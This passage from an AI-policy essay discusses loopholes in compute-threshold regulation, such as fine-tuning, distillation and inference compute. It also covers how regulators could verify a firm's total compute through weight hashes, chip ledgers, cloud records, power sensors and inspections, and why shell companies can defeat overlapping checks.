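Even accurate labels can hide how a model came about. Ansari summarises four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified in compute thresholds:

- A developer can fine-tune an existing model, using less compute than the threshold.
- It can transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, for example by distillation, in which the smaller model learns from the larger one's outputs.
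- It can train a small model below the threshold and then enlarge it.
- It can spend more compute when the model answers questions, after training has ended.

For fine-tuning and enlargement, the firm could record a hash of the weights at the start and end of every job. If a run of 4 × 10^25 operations began with the weights that an earlier run of 8 × 10^25 produced, the regulator could link the two by their matching hashes and count a total of 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. California's law already counts later fine-tuning. A firm could break the match by changing a single weight between the runs, but the second run would then start from weights with no recorded origin, which the firm would have to explain.

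Hashes don't help with distillation, because the smaller model starts with fresh weights and only the text it learns from connects it to the larger one. The two training runs would look unrelated in the chip records. Compute used to answer users is even harder to track, since it comes after the training run and may take place on a customer's machines. A regulator could cover these cases only by changing which compute counts under the law.

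### Combining several kinds of evidence

Recent work on verification combines overlapping methods because each is expected to fail sometimes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes one that works entirely outside the chips. Devices vetted by both sides would record a random sample of the data moving between servers or racks, while separate sensors measured the chips' power draw. The verifier would compare the readings with the declared jobs and look for three signs of hidden work: declared jobs running more slowly than they should, chips using more power than those jobs need, and an unexpected pattern in the physical measurements. The paper acknowledges various complications with these checks.

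This layer would be especially useful with firms that make their own chips, because a power sensor gives the same reading whoever holds the chip's keys. False firmware that halved the operation count would leave the power figure unchanged. The sensors wouldn't reveal an undeclared building, because somebody has to know about a site before installing them there.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it adds to the firm's total | What it misses |
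|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ledger | Chip maker, or the supplier of in-house chips | An outside count of chips | Resold chips and purchases through other companies |
| Cloud records | Cloud companies | Hours for each customer | Privately owned chips |
| Know-your-customer checks | Cloud companies | Accounts with the same owner | Unrelated companies that act for the developer |
| Random inspection | Regulator | False logs at declared sites | Undeclared sites |
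| Outside sensors and network taps | Regulator, or both sides of a treaty | Hidden work on declared chips | Undeclared sites |
| Factory-to-scrap sampling | Regulator, using the maker's list | Undeclared chips | Chips that the factory never listed |

A domestic regulator could start using several of these soon, since none of them requires a new chip. The main thing it lacks is the legal right to see the records, because the maker's ledger and the cloud companies' bills are private.

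Several overlapping methods are better than one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of missing 20,000 hidden chips, the chance that all three missed them would be 12.5%. But suppose the firm bought the chips through a shell company and housed them in a building that the shell company leased. The sales ledger, the electricity account and the site's registration would all accurately name the shell company, and none would lead to the firm. The extra records would add very little, and the regulator would do better to find out who owns the buyers.
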